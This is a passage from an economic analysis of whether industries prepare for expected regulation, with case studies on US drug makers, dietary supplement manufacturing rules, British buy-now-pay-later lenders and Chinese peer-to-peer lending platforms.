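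Companies' complaints after the law passed suggest that many were unprepared. Lederle Laboratories said early in 1963 that the new rules had forced it to "close out a lot of projects". That July, Lilly's medical director said the number of doctors registered to test its drugs had halved in two years because of the paperwork. Both companies wanted looser rules, so they had reason to exaggerate, and the two-year period Lilly described began well before the law passed. Still, a company already running trials to the new standard would have had less to change.

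### The industry's own safety commission

In the summer of 1962, with thalidomide in the news and Kefauver's bill revived, the drug makers' trade association set up and fully funded a Commission on Drug Safety. About half its members came from industry and half from universities. It had 17 subcommittees and nearly 200 scientists, who studied subjects such as birth defects and the design of clinical trials. After 18 months the commission made 116 recommendations.

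Louis Lasagna, a pharmacologist at Johns Hopkins University, had already suggested in 1959 that universities and drug companies jointly advise the government. The association agreed that a joint advisory body would be desirable but did nothing. Tobbell thinks the companies did not yet feel threatened enough by the FDA to act. They took up a similar plan three years later, when a stricter law had become likely. This is better evidence on timing than the efficacy review, although thalidomide had also given companies a scientific reason to study birth defects.

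Tobbell argues that the companies wanted to use the commission to influence how the FDA used its new powers and to prevent stricter laws later. The commission doesn't look like an attempt to stop the 1962 law, because it continued for more than a year after the law passed. Two of its recommendations fit Tobbell's argument well. It recommended that the FDA consult widely with outside experts, many of whom had ties to drug companies, and it recommended a permanent advisory body, which the commission's chairman compared to a supreme court. The commission probably did some useful scientific work, but it began too late to count as early preparation, and the companies hoped it would improve their image.

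### Holding down prices in 1993

Drug companies more clearly acted together when the threat was to their prices. Bill Clinton became president in January 1993 and put Hillary Clinton in charge of a task force on health care. That spring, leaks suggested that it would propose price controls on drugs. Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, asked whether the companies with the most to lose held down prices to avoid these controls.

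Merck promised in 1990 to raise prices no faster than inflation, and at first no other major drug company followed. By March 1993 nine companies had made the promise, and twelve more did so later that year. The trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce the promise collectively, with independent audits and a way to deal with free riders. The department refused on 1 October, because companies that agree on prices usually break competition law.

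Ellison and Wolfram collected the list prices of 106 best-selling drugs from 23 companies and measured how much each price changed over six-month periods. Of the 162 prices that changed between April and October 1993, 82 rose by almost exactly 4.2 percent. Price changes were not this concentrated in any other six-month period from 1989 to 1996. The companies seem to have coordinated without permission.

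The 4.2 percent figure is less impressive as a sacrifice. General inflation had been below 4 percent since 1991, so the figure was slightly more than the companies had promised. It matched the 1992 rise in the official index of drug makers' prices.

The researchers measured each company's exposure to regulation in two ways. The first was the share of its sales that came from drugs used mainly by the elderly, because the government could most easily control prices through Medicare, its insurance scheme for older people. The second was the number of years left on its patents, because a company with long patents would lose more from future price controls. Companies that relied more on sales to the elderly were more likely to choose the 4.2 percent rise, but this result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Patent life made no clear difference. In 1992 such companies had been less likely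 to choose a rise of about this size and more likely to choose a bigger one, which makes it easier to believe that the political threat changed their behaviour.

Companies with longer patents increased their political donations more. Some companies may therefore have tried to influence politicians through donations and others by lowering prices.

The effect was weaker on the prices buyers actually paid, which Ellison and Wolfram could observe only for antibiotics. A company that mainly wanted to impress politicians would concentrate on list prices, which are public, rather than discounts, which are private.

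The Clinton plan lost support after October 1993, and Congress abandoned it in September 1994. If companies had only postponed their price increases, they should then have caught up. Ellison and Wolfram found little sign that the most exposed companies did. Companies may have kept limiting increases out of habit, or price growth may have slowed for reasons unrelated to politics, such as changes in demand.

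Price restraint was a response to an expected law, but it did not make any medicine safer. It may even have harmed future patients, since research spending grew more slowly during the same period. We should expect threatened companies to offer price restraint much more readily than better testing, because a company can hold down a price in a day and raise it again later, while trials take years and the company can't get its money back if the law fails.

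### Publishing trials before 2007

A company that runs ten trials and publishes only the three that went well can make a poor drug look good. Registration makes this harder, because the company has to list each trial publicly when it starts. In 1997 Congress required companies to register trials of drugs for serious diseases, but many did not comply. Glaxo Wellcome announced a public register of its own trials in 1998, then let it lapse after merging with SmithKline Beecham in 2000 to form GlaxoSmithKline.

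In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline. He accused the company of hiding trials in which its antidepressant Paxil had failed to help children and teenagers and might have made some of them suicidal. The company settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trial results online. That same month, Eli Lilly announced its own plan to publish results.

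In September 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would refuse to publish trials that had not been registered. The journals gave researchers until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. Registrations in the main American registry rose from about 13,000 in May 2005 to nearly 23,000 in October. Universities and government agencies accounted for some of the increase, but drug companies also registered many trials, since they need journal articles to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs.

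The bill that would have made registration compulsory for most trials reached Congress in October 2004, after the lawsuit and the journals' announcement. The trade association opened a public database of trial results that same month, perhaps partly to make a law seem unnecessary. But registrations rose most around the journals' deadline, two years before Congress passed a law. The timing suggests that the journals led firms to register trials and that the lawsuit led GlaxoSmithKline to publish its results. The similarity between what firms did and what the law later required is little evidence that they acted in expectation of it, because legislators could copy what the journals and the settlement had already required.

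The journals succeeded because they set a deadline and could refuse publication, which companies badly wanted. They also told companies exactly which details to register, so no company had reason to wait to find out what the rule would require.

### Did large companies gain from the 1962 law?

Large drug companies had mostly fought the 1962 law, but it may have helped them. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American and British companies to separate the effect of FDA regulation from a general slowdown in drug discovery. Small American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in what their research produced. The largest had only a moderate decline, and they apparently gained more in sales from the reduced competition than they lost. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern, even though the large companies had not asked for the law.

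Large companies also get their drugs approved faster. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months, the FDA had approved more than 40 percent of applications from the largest companies but only 15 percent of those from small ones. Many economists would see this as a sign of capture, where an industry has gained control of its regulator.

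Carpenter and colleagues found a simpler explanation for much of the large companies' advantage in approval times. Officials know more about a company that has applied many times before, so they need less time to decide whether to trust its evidence. A company with about six more past applications tended to get approval about three months sooner. This familiarity accounts for 30 to 55 percent of the advantage. The FDA also tends to move faster on the first drugs for a disease, when patients are pressing hardest for a treatment, and large companies may be better at choosing diseases with well-organised patients. Together the two effects explain up to 70 percent of the advantage.

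Approval times didn't follow the pattern that political influence would predict. Foreign companies, which can't donate directly to American campaigns, got approvals about two months sooner than American ones. Older companies waited longer than younger ones. Spending on lobbying had no consistent effect, although the researchers had figures only for 1997 and 1998 and applied them to the whole period.

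*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show why a neutral regulator might behave this way. Approving a dangerous drug hurts the agency's reputation, and withdrawing the drug later does not undo the damage, so the agency gains by waiting for more information. It has less to learn about a company it knows well, so it stops waiting sooner. In the model, this holds even if the familiar company's safety record is slightly worse than average. Carpenter concludes that we can't infer capture just because a regulation favours large firms.

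These findings don't contradict Thomas's. Thomas measured what companies' research produced, while Carpenter and colleagues measured how long the FDA took to review drugs already submitted. A small company that abandoned a drug because it couldn't afford the trials would affect Thomas's results but not theirs. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that political influence could still operate before submission, a possibility they did not test.

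It is risky to infer who wanted a rule from who profited by it. Straight-whiskey distillers campaigned for the 1906 law but gained little that lasted, while the big drug companies resisted the 1962 law and probably gained from it overall.

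## Did supplement makers adopt quality controls during the long wait for a rule?

Some supplement makers adopted quality controls before the rule, but the smallest companies did the least, and much of what the others did was already compulsory. In the United States, the final rule on manufacturing dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbal pills, came almost thirteen years after the law that authorised it. The rule can't have surprised the companies, because the industry wrote the first draft.

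| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 1994 | The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act lets the FDA set manufacturing rules, modelled on those for food |
| November 1995 | Industry representatives send the FDA an outline |
| February 1997 | The FDA publishes the outline and asks for comments |
| March 2003 | The FDA proposes a rule |
| June 2007 | The FDA issues the final rule |
| June 2008 | Companies with 500 or more employees must comply |
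| June 2009 | Companies with 20 to 499 employees must comply |
| June 2010 | Everyone else must comply |

The dates come from the FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacturing, Packaging, Labeling, or Holding Operations* (2007), which contains the final rule and the agency's reasons for it. The rule requires manufacturers to confirm the identity of the dietary ingredients they buy, keep a written recipe for each product, record how they made every batch and check that the batch meets their specifications. Mistakes in these steps can injure people. The FDA mentions multivitamins that contained far too much vitamin D, and herbal products contaminated with a kind of foxglove that can poison the heart.

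In the worked example's terms, a manager could see from 1994 that p, the chance of a rule, was fairly high. From 1997 q was fairly high too, because anyone could read the rule's outline. No scandal rushed the rule through, as the thalidomide scandal had with the 1962 drug law. The government also surveyed factories during the wait and inspected them afterwards, so this case is an unusually good test of early preparation. One weakness is that the 1994 law allowed the FDA to write a rule but set no deadline, so nobody knew when one would come. Another is that the threat of a rule never clearly receded, so we can't check whether firms spend less when a rule becomes less likely.

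### What were factories doing in 2000?

*Survey of Manufacturing Practices in the Dietary Supplement Industry* (Cates, Karns and colleagues, 2004) reports a survey of plants conducted for the FDA between November 1999 and February 2000. Of the 966 establishments sampled, about half were ineligible, mostly because they had closed, had disconnected their phones or had no supplement business. About half of the rest replied, producing 238 completed questionnaires.

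When the FDA proposed the rule in 2003, it cited this survey's finding that 36 percent of establishments followed no published model of good manufacturing practice. The table shows how the answers varied with company size. The figures for the 1997 outline combine two of the survey's results.

| | Under 20 employees | 20 to 500 | Over 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed no published model | 48% | 27% | 11% |
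| Based procedures on the 1997 outline | 13% | 24% | 34% |
| Tested raw materials | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Tested products during or after production | 56% | 80% | 73% |
| Had written procedures to prevent mix-ups and contamination | 40% | 76% | 87% |
| Number of plants that replied | 110 | 114 | 14 |

The figures for large companies are very rough because only 14 of their plants replied. The true share of large companies' plants without a model could be from about 3 to 36 percent. Some plants refused to take part because they distrusted the FDA, and their practices may have been worse than average.

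The 36 percent figure is probably too high, though. One company pointed out to the FDA that only 63 of the 238 plants, or 26.5 percent, had answered "no" when asked if they followed a model. The higher figure seems to include plants that skipped the question. The survey also covered importers and distributors, and at least 29 of the 63 said they didn't make supplements. Excluding those plants leaves 34 of the 193 that answered, or about 18 percent, following no model. The FDA accepted that its figures needed correcting and adjusted its cost estimates.

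Plants that followed a model were not necessarily preparing early for the rule. About 65 percent of the plants with a model used the FDA's general food rules, which already applied to supplement factories. These rules are mainly about cleanliness, so a plant could follow them fully and still put the wrong herb in a capsule. The FDA's drug rules were another common model. Eight of the 14 large plants also made drugs, and nine based their supplement procedures on the drug rules. Large companies may have had better controls because the government already regulated their other products.

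The best evidence of early preparation is that 31 percent of the plants with a model, or about a fifth of all plants, had used the 1997 outline. A plant had little reason to copy a draft rule unless it expected something similar to become law. But because industry representatives wrote the outline, some plants that reported using it may not have changed their practices. The survey also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether plants adopted these controls before or after they began to expect a rule.

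Having a model on paper is also much easier than complying with a rule. The questionnaire defined good manufacturing practices as procedures a company "may have written, adopted, or may follow in practice", so a written manual could count even if nobody used it. No inspector checked the answers. The FDA's figures on product testing included tests by sight, smell or taste, which are unlikely to show how much vitamin D is in a tablet. Almost all plants that bought ingredients asked at least some suppliers for a certificate of test results, but about a quarter of those plants did not check whether the certificates were reliable.

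### Certification and recalls

Companies could also seek outside proof of quality. The National Nutritional Foods Association, a trade group, was introducing a certification programme for good manufacturing practice, and ConsumerLab.com, a private testing company, was introducing a seal for products. The US Pharmacopeia, a private standards body, published standards for the strength and purity of vitamins and for how well tablets dissolved.

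The FDA did not report how many companies had joined any of these schemes. The nearest figure is the share of plants that had based their procedures on the trade group's standard, about 18 percent, and probably far fewer had passed an audit. The FDA said companies with certificates tended to sell more expensive products. They may therefore have wanted to attract careful customers rather than prepare for the rule.

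Recalls provide only weak evidence that companies improved their quality controls as the rule approached. Manufacturing problems caused an average of 19.5 recalls a year in the 1990s and about 10 a year from 2000 to 2005, even though sales grew from about $4 billion in 1994 to $20 billion in 2004. But more than a third of the recalls in the 1990s happened in 1998. Without that year, the decade's average falls to 14. The number of recalls also depends on how hard anyone looks for defects.

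### Why didn't more companies prepare?

The FDA's explanation in 2003 was mostly about customers, who can't see whether a pill contains what the label says and may not be able to tell even after taking it for years. Companies rarely advertised that their factories were better than their competitors', partly because they feared discrediting all supplements. In one survey, 34 percent of consumers believed that the government already regulated supplements to make sure they were safe and did what they claimed. A company gains little by paying for controls that its customers think the law already requires. The threat of lawsuits was also weak, because an injured customer would struggle to prove that poor manufacturing was the cause.

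This explains why market pressure didn't lead every company to adopt good controls, but not why the expectation of a rule also failed to do so. The costs in the final rule suggest a reason.

| Company size | One-off cost per plant | Yearly cost per plant | Typical yearly revenue per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 employees | $26,000 | $46,000 | Under $1 million |
| 20 to 499 | $20,000 | $184,000 | $5 million to $10 million |
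| 500 or more | $31,000 | $69,000 | $10 million to $50 million |

Most of the cost is for testing, record-keeping and other work that a plant has to repeat every year. Starting this work early adds years of spending, whereas installing a machine early only brings forward a purchase the plant would have to make anyway. Based on the FDA's average figures, a very small plant that started in 2000 instead of 2010 would have spent an extra $460,000, far more than it could have saved by avoiding a last-minute rush. Unless customers would pay more for tested pills, it would have made sense for such a plant to write its procedures early and leave the testing until the deadline.

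The generous deadlines and changes to the rule also reduced the penalty for waiting. The 2003 proposal would have cost a very small plant $90,000 a year, about twice as much as the final version, mainly because it required more tests of finished products. The proposal also covered companies that only supplied ingredients, but the final rule did not. A company that started complying with the proposal in 2003 would have paid for some tests that the final rule did not require.

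The rule would cost the smallest companies the most relative to revenue, about 4 percent. The figures in the table imply less than 1 percent for large companies. Medium-sized companies would pay the most in dollars because they made many separate batches, although one plant that reported about 30,000 batches a year raised their average considerably. The FDA expected the rule to put 140 very small and 32 small manufacturers at risk of closing.

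Several companies complained that the rule was anti-competitive, and a few others wanted small firms to comply at the same time as large ones. The FDA replied that more than a thousand producers would still be competing. Large companies stood to gain if small ones closed, as they do under any rule with high fixed costs. But most commenters supported the idea of manufacturing rules, so the comments don't show that large companies wanted the rule in order to harm small ones.

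### What did inspectors find after the rule took effect?

Inspectors found many problems once the rule applied, which suggests that most companies had not used the wait to prepare. The table combines two sets of figures released by the FDA. The first comes from The Tan Sheet's *Increase Continues In Supplement GMP Noncompliance* (2014), and the second counts the forms on which inspectors list apparent violations.

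| Fiscal year | Inspections that found noncompliance, preliminary FDA figures | Inspections that led to a citation form |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 41% | |
| 2009 | 43% | |
| 2010 | 61% | |
| 2011 | 75% | |
| 2012 | 64% | 70% |
| 2013 | 69% | 65% |
| 2014 | | 62% |
| 2015 | | 62% (US sites) |
| 2020 | | 52% (US sites) |
| 2025 | | 48% (US sites) |

The citation figures for 2012 to 2014 come from three trade press articles: Long (2013), *FDA GMP inspectors cite 70% of dietary supplement firms*; Long (2014), *FDA Data*; and Long (2015), *More supplement manufacturers complying with FDA GMP regulations, but room for improvement*. The later figures come from ConsumerLab's *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026), though an earlier ConsumerLab release dates the 2020 figure to the previous fiscal year. The 2025 results cover 800 sites, including 80 abroad, and inspectors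 cited 72.5 percent of those abroad. The 69 percent for 2013 and the 62 percent for 2014 come from different counts, so comparing them overstates the improvement. The citation forms alone show a fall of only three points.

Citation forms exaggerate how badly companies were doing. FDA Law Blog's *The FDA Dietary Supplement Numbers Game* points out that the forms record one inspector's observations rather than an agency finding, and that they are common in other industries. An inspector can cite a plant for a can of soda in the wrong place. A plant is also more likely to violate at least one requirement when a rule has many. A plant with a 95 percent chance of meeting each of 20 separate requirements has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one.

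But in fiscal 2013 inspectors found an average of seven violations each time they cited a plant, while plants with occasional slips like these would average fewer than two. About 15 percent of the firms inspected that year had not tested an ingredient's identity before using it, one of the most basic requirements. In preliminary figures, the FDA classified 28 percent of that year's inspections as serious enough for official action, such as a warning letter. That is probably a better measure of how many inspected companies were badly unprepared.

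A former FDA compliance officer told Long that most of the cited companies lacked qualified staff and had not budgeted for quality control and testing. The officer said the agency had run a large educational campaign, "but many firms were not listening". However, the industry was growing quickly, so some of these firms may not have existed during the wait, in which case they could not have prepared then.

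The FDA also doesn't choose companies at random, although in 2014 the head of its supplement division described inspections as "primarily random", with some follow-up visits. *Dietary Supplements* (2025), the agency's current instructions to inspectors, gives priority to companies with recent recalls, bad previous inspections or high-risk products, and to those the FDA has never inspected. The citation rate is therefore probably higher than the rate for the whole industry. The FDA had heard estimates that the rule covered about 4,000 firms, and its inspectors cited 270 in 2013, so at least about 7 percent of the industry had apparent violations that year. The range from 7 to 65 percent is too wide to show how well the typical company had prepared. Changes in how the FDA chooses companies could also explain part of the improvement since then.

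The pattern by company size is more informative. The rate of noncompliance was lowest in 2008 and 2009, when the rule was taking effect for larger companies, and rose as it took effect for smaller ones. Much of fiscal 2008 fell before any company had to comply, so that year's figure is hard to interpret. From 2008 to 2013, the FDA did not recommend official action against any supplement company with 500 or more employees. There were few such companies, but this is consistent with the survey, in which large companies reported better controls long before the rule applied.

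Many companies may have kept waiting even after the deadline. In 2013 the FDA inspected about one in ten of the firms it thought the rule covered, and a first citation usually led to a request for corrections rather than a penalty. Kabco Pharmaceuticals, a contract manufacturer in New York, received a warning letter in 2010, but the government did not sue until 2012. Pieter Cohen, a doctor who studies supplement safety, suspected that most companies found it cheaper to deal with a citation than to run a first-rate factory. Inspections have since become more common. NutraIngredients-USA's *Is FDA exploring how to leverage third-party audit information for cGMP compliance?* (2025) gives an average of 500 to 600 a year, and the FDA inspected 800 sites in fiscal 2025. But according to ConsumerLab, the agency still visits a small fraction of factories each year.

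### Who wants a compulsory register of supplements?

Supplement companies are now waiting for another possible law. The FDA doesn't have a complete list of the supplements on sale, and its estimates of their number range from 80,000 to 100,000. The Dietary Supplement Listing Act would require companies to send the FDA each product's name, ingredients, label and health claims, which the public could search online. Senator Dick Durbin proposed the bill in 2022 and 2024 without success, and has since introduced it again, according to Nutrition Insight's *Supplement industry stakeholders debate mandatory product listing in the US*. Stern (2026) reports in *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms* that trade groups are taking the bill more seriously because the Democrats won the November 2026 elections. But if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027,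 it will have to be introduced again.

| | Council for Responsible Nutrition | Natural Products Association |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks for | Manufacturers and ingredient suppliers | Manufacturers, ingredient suppliers and retailers |
| Position | Supports the bill | Opposes the bill |
| Main reasons | The FDA can't police products it doesn't know about; a public list would increase trust | More paperwork and cost; the FDA could use the list against lawful products; dishonest companies would ignore it |

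The Council led the creation of a voluntary register, the Supplement OWL, in 2016. It has also campaigned for a compulsory register for more than a decade. If it had wanted to forestall a law, we would expect it to argue instead that the voluntary register made a compulsory one unnecessary. RAPS's *A mandatory dietary supplement registry* (2020), which favours a compulsory register, uses the voluntary one as evidence that companies of all sizes can enter their products easily. This resembles Urpelainen's model, in which a frontrunner shows the regulator that a rule is affordable. But uploading a label doesn't make a pill purer, so the register is a much smaller commitment than testing ingredients.

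Companies that already list their products voluntarily would pay little extra under the bill, while their competitors would have to start listing theirs. The added cost to competitors would be small, and few would close because of it. If listing a product costs $200, that adds 20 cents a bottle for a company that sells 1,000 bottles and a fifth of a cent for one that sells 100,000. The Council's draft of the law would also stop the FDA from refusing or delaying a listing, so an established company couldn't easily use the register to keep a newcomer out.

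The Council's members have more to gain if the register exposes competitors that use illegal ingredients, since regulators, rival companies and lawyers could search it. That motive is closer to wanting fair competition than to wanting to raise honest rivals' costs. Members may also hope that a mild law will address the complaint that supplements are unregulated, making a stricter law, such as one requiring FDA approval before sale, less likely.

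The Association's objection that dishonest companies would ignore the register is plausible, given how many companies broke the manufacturing rule when inspections were rare. Supporters reply that a missing listing would be much easier to prove than a badly run factory, because the FDA would only have to check a bottle on a shop shelf against its database. The Association's members are not obviously less careful than the Council's. The Association, formerly the National Nutritional Foods Association, was certifying factories years before the FDA required good manufacturing practice, and its chief executive, Daniel Fabricant, used to run the FDA's supplement division.

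## How did financial technology firms act before their rules arrived?

British instalment lenders changed their warnings and contracts years before the law arrived, but they kept lending to many people who would probably have failed the checks it would require. China's peer-to-peer lenders were websites that matched small investors with borrowers. Some of them arranged for banks to hold their customers' money, as the new rules required, but the government still closed the whole sector.

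An online lender loses little by starting late because it can rewrite a checkout page in weeks, whereas a supplement maker has to hire and train laboratory staff. Lenders may therefore not prepare sooner than supplement makers, even though they can change faster.

### What did British lenders change?

In October 2021, eight months after the government announced that it would regulate "buy now, pay later" loans, Klarna added clearer warnings to its British checkout, along with an option to pay in full. In February 2022, Klarna and three competitors, Clearpay, Laybuy and Openpay, rewrote contract terms that the FCA thought might be unfair. Klarna began reporting to credit agencies in June.

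The new contract terms came in the middle of the wait, but they were a response to existing law rather than early preparation for the expected law. The FCA did not yet regulate these loans, but it could already enforce general consumer law against unfair terms, and it had put pressure on all four companies.

The checkout warnings are better evidence, because Woolard had complained in his review that customers didn't understand what they were signing. But improvement across the industry was uneven. When the FCA examined lenders' websites for its 2025 consultation, it found that some still presented the benefits first and mentioned late fees on the last page, or behind a link. The FCA's *Deferred Payment Credit (unregulated Buy Now Pay Later)* (2025) reports that 23 percent of users in 2024 didn't know they could be charged for missing a payment, up from 19 percent in 2022. The rise may be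 because newer users knew less, but the figures don't show that customers understood the loans better as the law came closer.

### Why would a lender check credit without a law?

Instalment lenders have a commercial reason to check credit, since they lose money when customers don't repay. Shops pay them a fee of 3 to 5 percent of each purchase. On the average purchase of £88, a 4 percent fee brings in about £3.50. If the customer pays a third up front and then defaults, the lender loses about £59, which is roughly what it earns in fees from 17 purchases. One lender told the FCA that a search of a credit agency's records costs 22p. At that price, searching pays for itself if it prevents one such default in every 267 loans.

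Lenders also have a commercial reason to report to the agencies. Many report to some of them in exchange for data on their own applicants, according to the FCA's final rules. Klarna may have wanted that data whatever Parliament did. But reporting can also drive customers away. In the FCA's survey, 11 percent of users said they chose these loans because borrowing would not affect their credit score. When China's largest lender of this kind joined the national credit registry in 2021, its customers cut their use by 14 percent. If Klarna expected to lose some British customers in the same way, its reporting was a real investment in safety, whatever its motive.

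The content test is more useful here if we separate two things a lender can check about a customer. The first is whether the customer will repay, which matters to the lender's profits. The second is whether the customer can repay without skipping the rent or borrowing elsewhere, which matters mainly to the customer. The coming rules required lenders to check both. Competition and bad debts explain why lenders checked the first, so early preparation for the rules should show up mostly in whether they also checked the second.

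### How many lenders already met the standard?

The FCA estimated in 2025 that 24 lenders would come under the new rules. It had already authorised 16 of them for other business, such as ordinary loans, including two of the three largest. It assumed that the smaller authorised lenders were already running the required checks on their instalment customers, because they had to run them on their other borrowers. If so, up to two-thirds of lenders met the standard a year before it applied.

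This is an assumption, and other evidence in the same document suggests it overstates how far lenders were already complying. Some lenders told the FCA that between 10 and 30 percent of their customers would fail the checks, so those lenders can't have been applying them fully. The FCA also found that some providers did no credit checks at all.

The FCA estimated how much lending the rules would stop by running its own version of the checks on loans that the three largest lenders had approved up to February 2024. It rejected anyone with an outstanding court judgment for debt or a payment on another loan more than 90 days late. It approved the rest if their usual bank balance exceeded the purchase price or their estimated spare income would cover the repayments.

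| | Share from customers who would have failed |
|---|---|
| Value of purchases | 18% |
| Missed payments | 29% |
| Late fees | 53% |
| Debt collection cases | 60% |

Lenders have better information than the FCA's simple model uses, so some of these rejections would have been mistakes. But the customers the model would have rejected got into trouble much more often than the others. The three largest lenders made over 90 percent of these loans, and two of them already had the FCA's permission for other lending and knew how to carry out the full checks. The data combine several years, so we can't tell whether lenders became stricter after the 2021 announcement.

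Lenders reported that 3.4 million customers missed a payment in 2023. The FCA estimated 3.6 million for 2024 by scaling up ten months of data. Someone who missed a payment in November may already have been counted for missing one in March, so the true number was probably between 3 million and 3.6 million. Some people are also counted more than once because they borrowed from several lenders. Even so, missed payments were common in a product with about 11 million users.

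A missed payment doesn't prove that the loan left the customer worse off. In a separate study, the FCA compared similar customers with different credit limits and found no clear evidence that borrowing more this way led to arrears on other debts 7 to 12 months later. A lender could reasonably have doubted that stricter checks would help most of its customers.

### Why did lenders leave the affordability checks until last?

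Lenders spend little on the checks compared with what they lose on the loans they have to refuse. The table gives the FCA's central estimates of the industry's yearly cost of meeting the creditworthiness rules.

| Cost | Per year |
|---|---|
| Keeping the checking systems up to date | £0.4 million |
| Buying data from credit agencies | £11.0 million |
| Lost profit on fees from shops | £61.1 million |
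| Lost profit on late fees | £15.5 million |

Nearly nine-tenths of the cost is lost profit. Setting up the systems adds a one-time cost of only about £4 million. A lender that introduced the full checks in 2022 would have given up four years of profit on the loans it refused, just to avoid a last-minute rush on a fairly small software project. Supplement makers faced the same problem with product testing.

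The estimate of lost profits may be too high. The FCA CBA Panel's *CBA Panel advice* (2025), outside economists' review of a draft, objected that the FCA treated purchases as lost when a loan was refused, though shoppers might pay by card instead. This is a good objection to the estimate of the rules' cost to the economy, but it matters less to a lender's decision, since Klarna earns nothing when a customer it has refused pays with a debit card. Lenders may still lose less than the table suggests because, according to the FCA, their checks would probably have improved without the rules.

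Lenders didn't obviously rush to make loans before the deadline either. Growth in the value of purchases slowed as the market matured, from 59 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in 2023 and about 18 percent in 2024. The exemption for loans made before the deadline was worth much less than the one for old trucks, because most of these loans last only weeks and lenders couldn't build up a lasting stock of exempt ones.

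### Did the plan stall because lenders objected?

The government published a draft law in February 2023 and then made little visible progress until October 2024, after a change of government. Press reports in July 2023 said that ministers were likely to shelve the plan, partly because some large lenders had warned that they might leave Britain. Those warnings may have caused the delay, but ministers were also planning to rewrite the Consumer Credit Act, the main law on lending, and the Treasury later assessed the option of not regulating instalment loans until the rewrite was done.

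We can apply the reversal test to the delay because the law had become less likely. Klarna kept reporting to the credit agencies. But lenders took debt collection action against about 740,000 customers in the first ten months of 2024, compared with 687,000 in the whole of 2023. Late fees rose from £28.9 million to a projected £42.3 million, though Klarna had only begun charging them in Britain in March 2023. The figures don't show whether lenders relaxed their standards because the law was less likely, sent debts to collectors sooner, or had poorer customers after two years of high inflation.

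Lenders that waited also got an easier rule. The Consumer Credit Act makes most lenders give customers long documents in a set form before a loan. After complaints that these documents didn't suit quick online purchases, the government decided not to require most of them for instalment loans. A lender that had built its checkout around them in 2021 would have wasted money.

### What did Klarna and its competitors ask for?

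Klarna welcomed regulation in Britain, but in New Zealand it backed a voluntary code while the government was still deciding whether to legislate. These positions are consistent if Klarna thought a law was almost certain in Britain but could still be prevented in New Zealand. New Zealand brought the loans under its consumer credit law anyway in 2024.

Six instalment lenders answered the FCA's 2025 consultation. They supported its general approach but wanted to show fewer facts at the most prominent point of the checkout. The FCA agreed to move several, including information about the customer's right to take a complaint to an ombudsman. Almost no one opposed credit checks, even on loans under £50. Lenders mainly worried that the FCA or the ombudsman would expect too much checking for such small sums. One complained that the law exempts shops that lend to their own customers, because a large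 retailer could offer the same loans without following the rules.

The FCA acknowledges that the new rules may give authorised lenders a short-term advantage, because they already have most of the necessary systems. Its estimates imply that a small lender without authorisation would pay about £250,000 to prepare, not including the cost of regular reports to the regulator. This is consistent with big lenders wanting to raise their rivals' costs, but the three largest had few customers left to win from small competitors because they already had over 90 percent of the market. Any advantage would have come mostly at one another's expense.

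Clearpay, probably the only large lender that lacked authorisation, also supported the rules. On the day they took effect, Vidal (2026) presented Clearpay's case in *BNPL regulation is proof that industry and regulators can work together successfully*, arguing that regulation could protect customers without harming the industry. Praise for a law on the day it begins is weak evidence of support, but if the company with the most catching up to do was content with the rules, they can't have been very harsh.

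### What has happened since July 2026?

No large lender had to stop lending, because the government gave existing lenders temporary permission to continue while they applied for authorisation. By August 2026, the FCA had 15 lenders on its temporary list, compared with the eight unauthorised lenders it had counted a year earlier. Six of the 15 are credit unions, which may explain most of the difference. Clearpay is on the list, and many of the others are small specialists, such as a company that lends for fertility treatment.

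It is too early to say how many lenders the rules will drive out. Those with temporary permission have until January 2027 to apply for authorisation, and the FCA can then take six months or more to decide. Exits under the rules also have to be compared with earlier ones. Openpay left Britain in 2022 and Laybuy collapsed in 2024, when higher interest rates had made funding expensive for lenders.

Reliable figures on refusals and market shares will also take time. Lenders with temporary permission don't have to send the FCA regular data until it authorises them, and the others got extra time for their first detailed returns. In *A £3bn reckoning that will reshape buy now, pay later*, City AM's Norman (2026) called the rules a £3 billion clampdown. That is close to the FCA's forecast of £2.7 billion in costs over ten years, about half of which would fall on shops rather than lenders.

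The British rules may also affect customers elsewhere. *Amid deregulation, US BNPL firms look to Europe for guidance* (Winokur Munk, 2026) reports that lenders may tighten their American checks because of rules abroad, even as the United States deregulates. Lenders told the FCA that they preferred to run one automated system for British loans of all sizes, and the same preference could lead an international lender to use similar checks in several countries. If so, comparing a regulated country with an unregulated one would understate the effect of the rules.

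### Chinese peer-to-peer lending

A peer-to-peer lending platform is supposed to introduce investors to borrowers and leave the risk of default with the investors. Many Chinese platforms went beyond this role by promising fixed returns, pooling investors' money, or using new deposits to pay earlier investors. Ezubao, which collapsed in December 2015, had taken about 50 billion yuan (more than $7 billion) from some 900,000 people, largely for projects that didn't exist.

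| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The government says platforms should only match lenders with borrowers, and should keep customers' money at a bank |
| December 2015 | Regulators publish draft rules |
| August 2016 | Regulators issue the rules and give platforms a year to comply |
| 2017 | Regulators publish detailed requirements on custody in February and disclosure in August, then restrict cash loans in December |
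| June 2018 | The deadline for registering platforms passes without a national system in place |
| January 2019 | Instructions emerge telling local officials to close most platforms |
| November 2020 | No platforms remain |

The number of platforms fell 44 percent, from 3,383 in January 2016 to 1,883 in March 2018. Some of those that left were frauds and others were honest businesses that couldn't afford to comply, so we can't infer from the decline how many platforms prepared.

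Custody was the main safety investment. A bank held investors' money in separate accounts to keep the platform from spending it. Yirendai, a large platform listed in New York, used China Guangfa Bank. The rules required this kind of arrangement, but platforms also had a commercial reason for it after the Ezubao fraud, because investors wanted assurance that their money was safe. Listed companies also had to disclose more about their loans to shareholders. The largest platforms could therefore have adopted both custody and disclosure without expecting a law.

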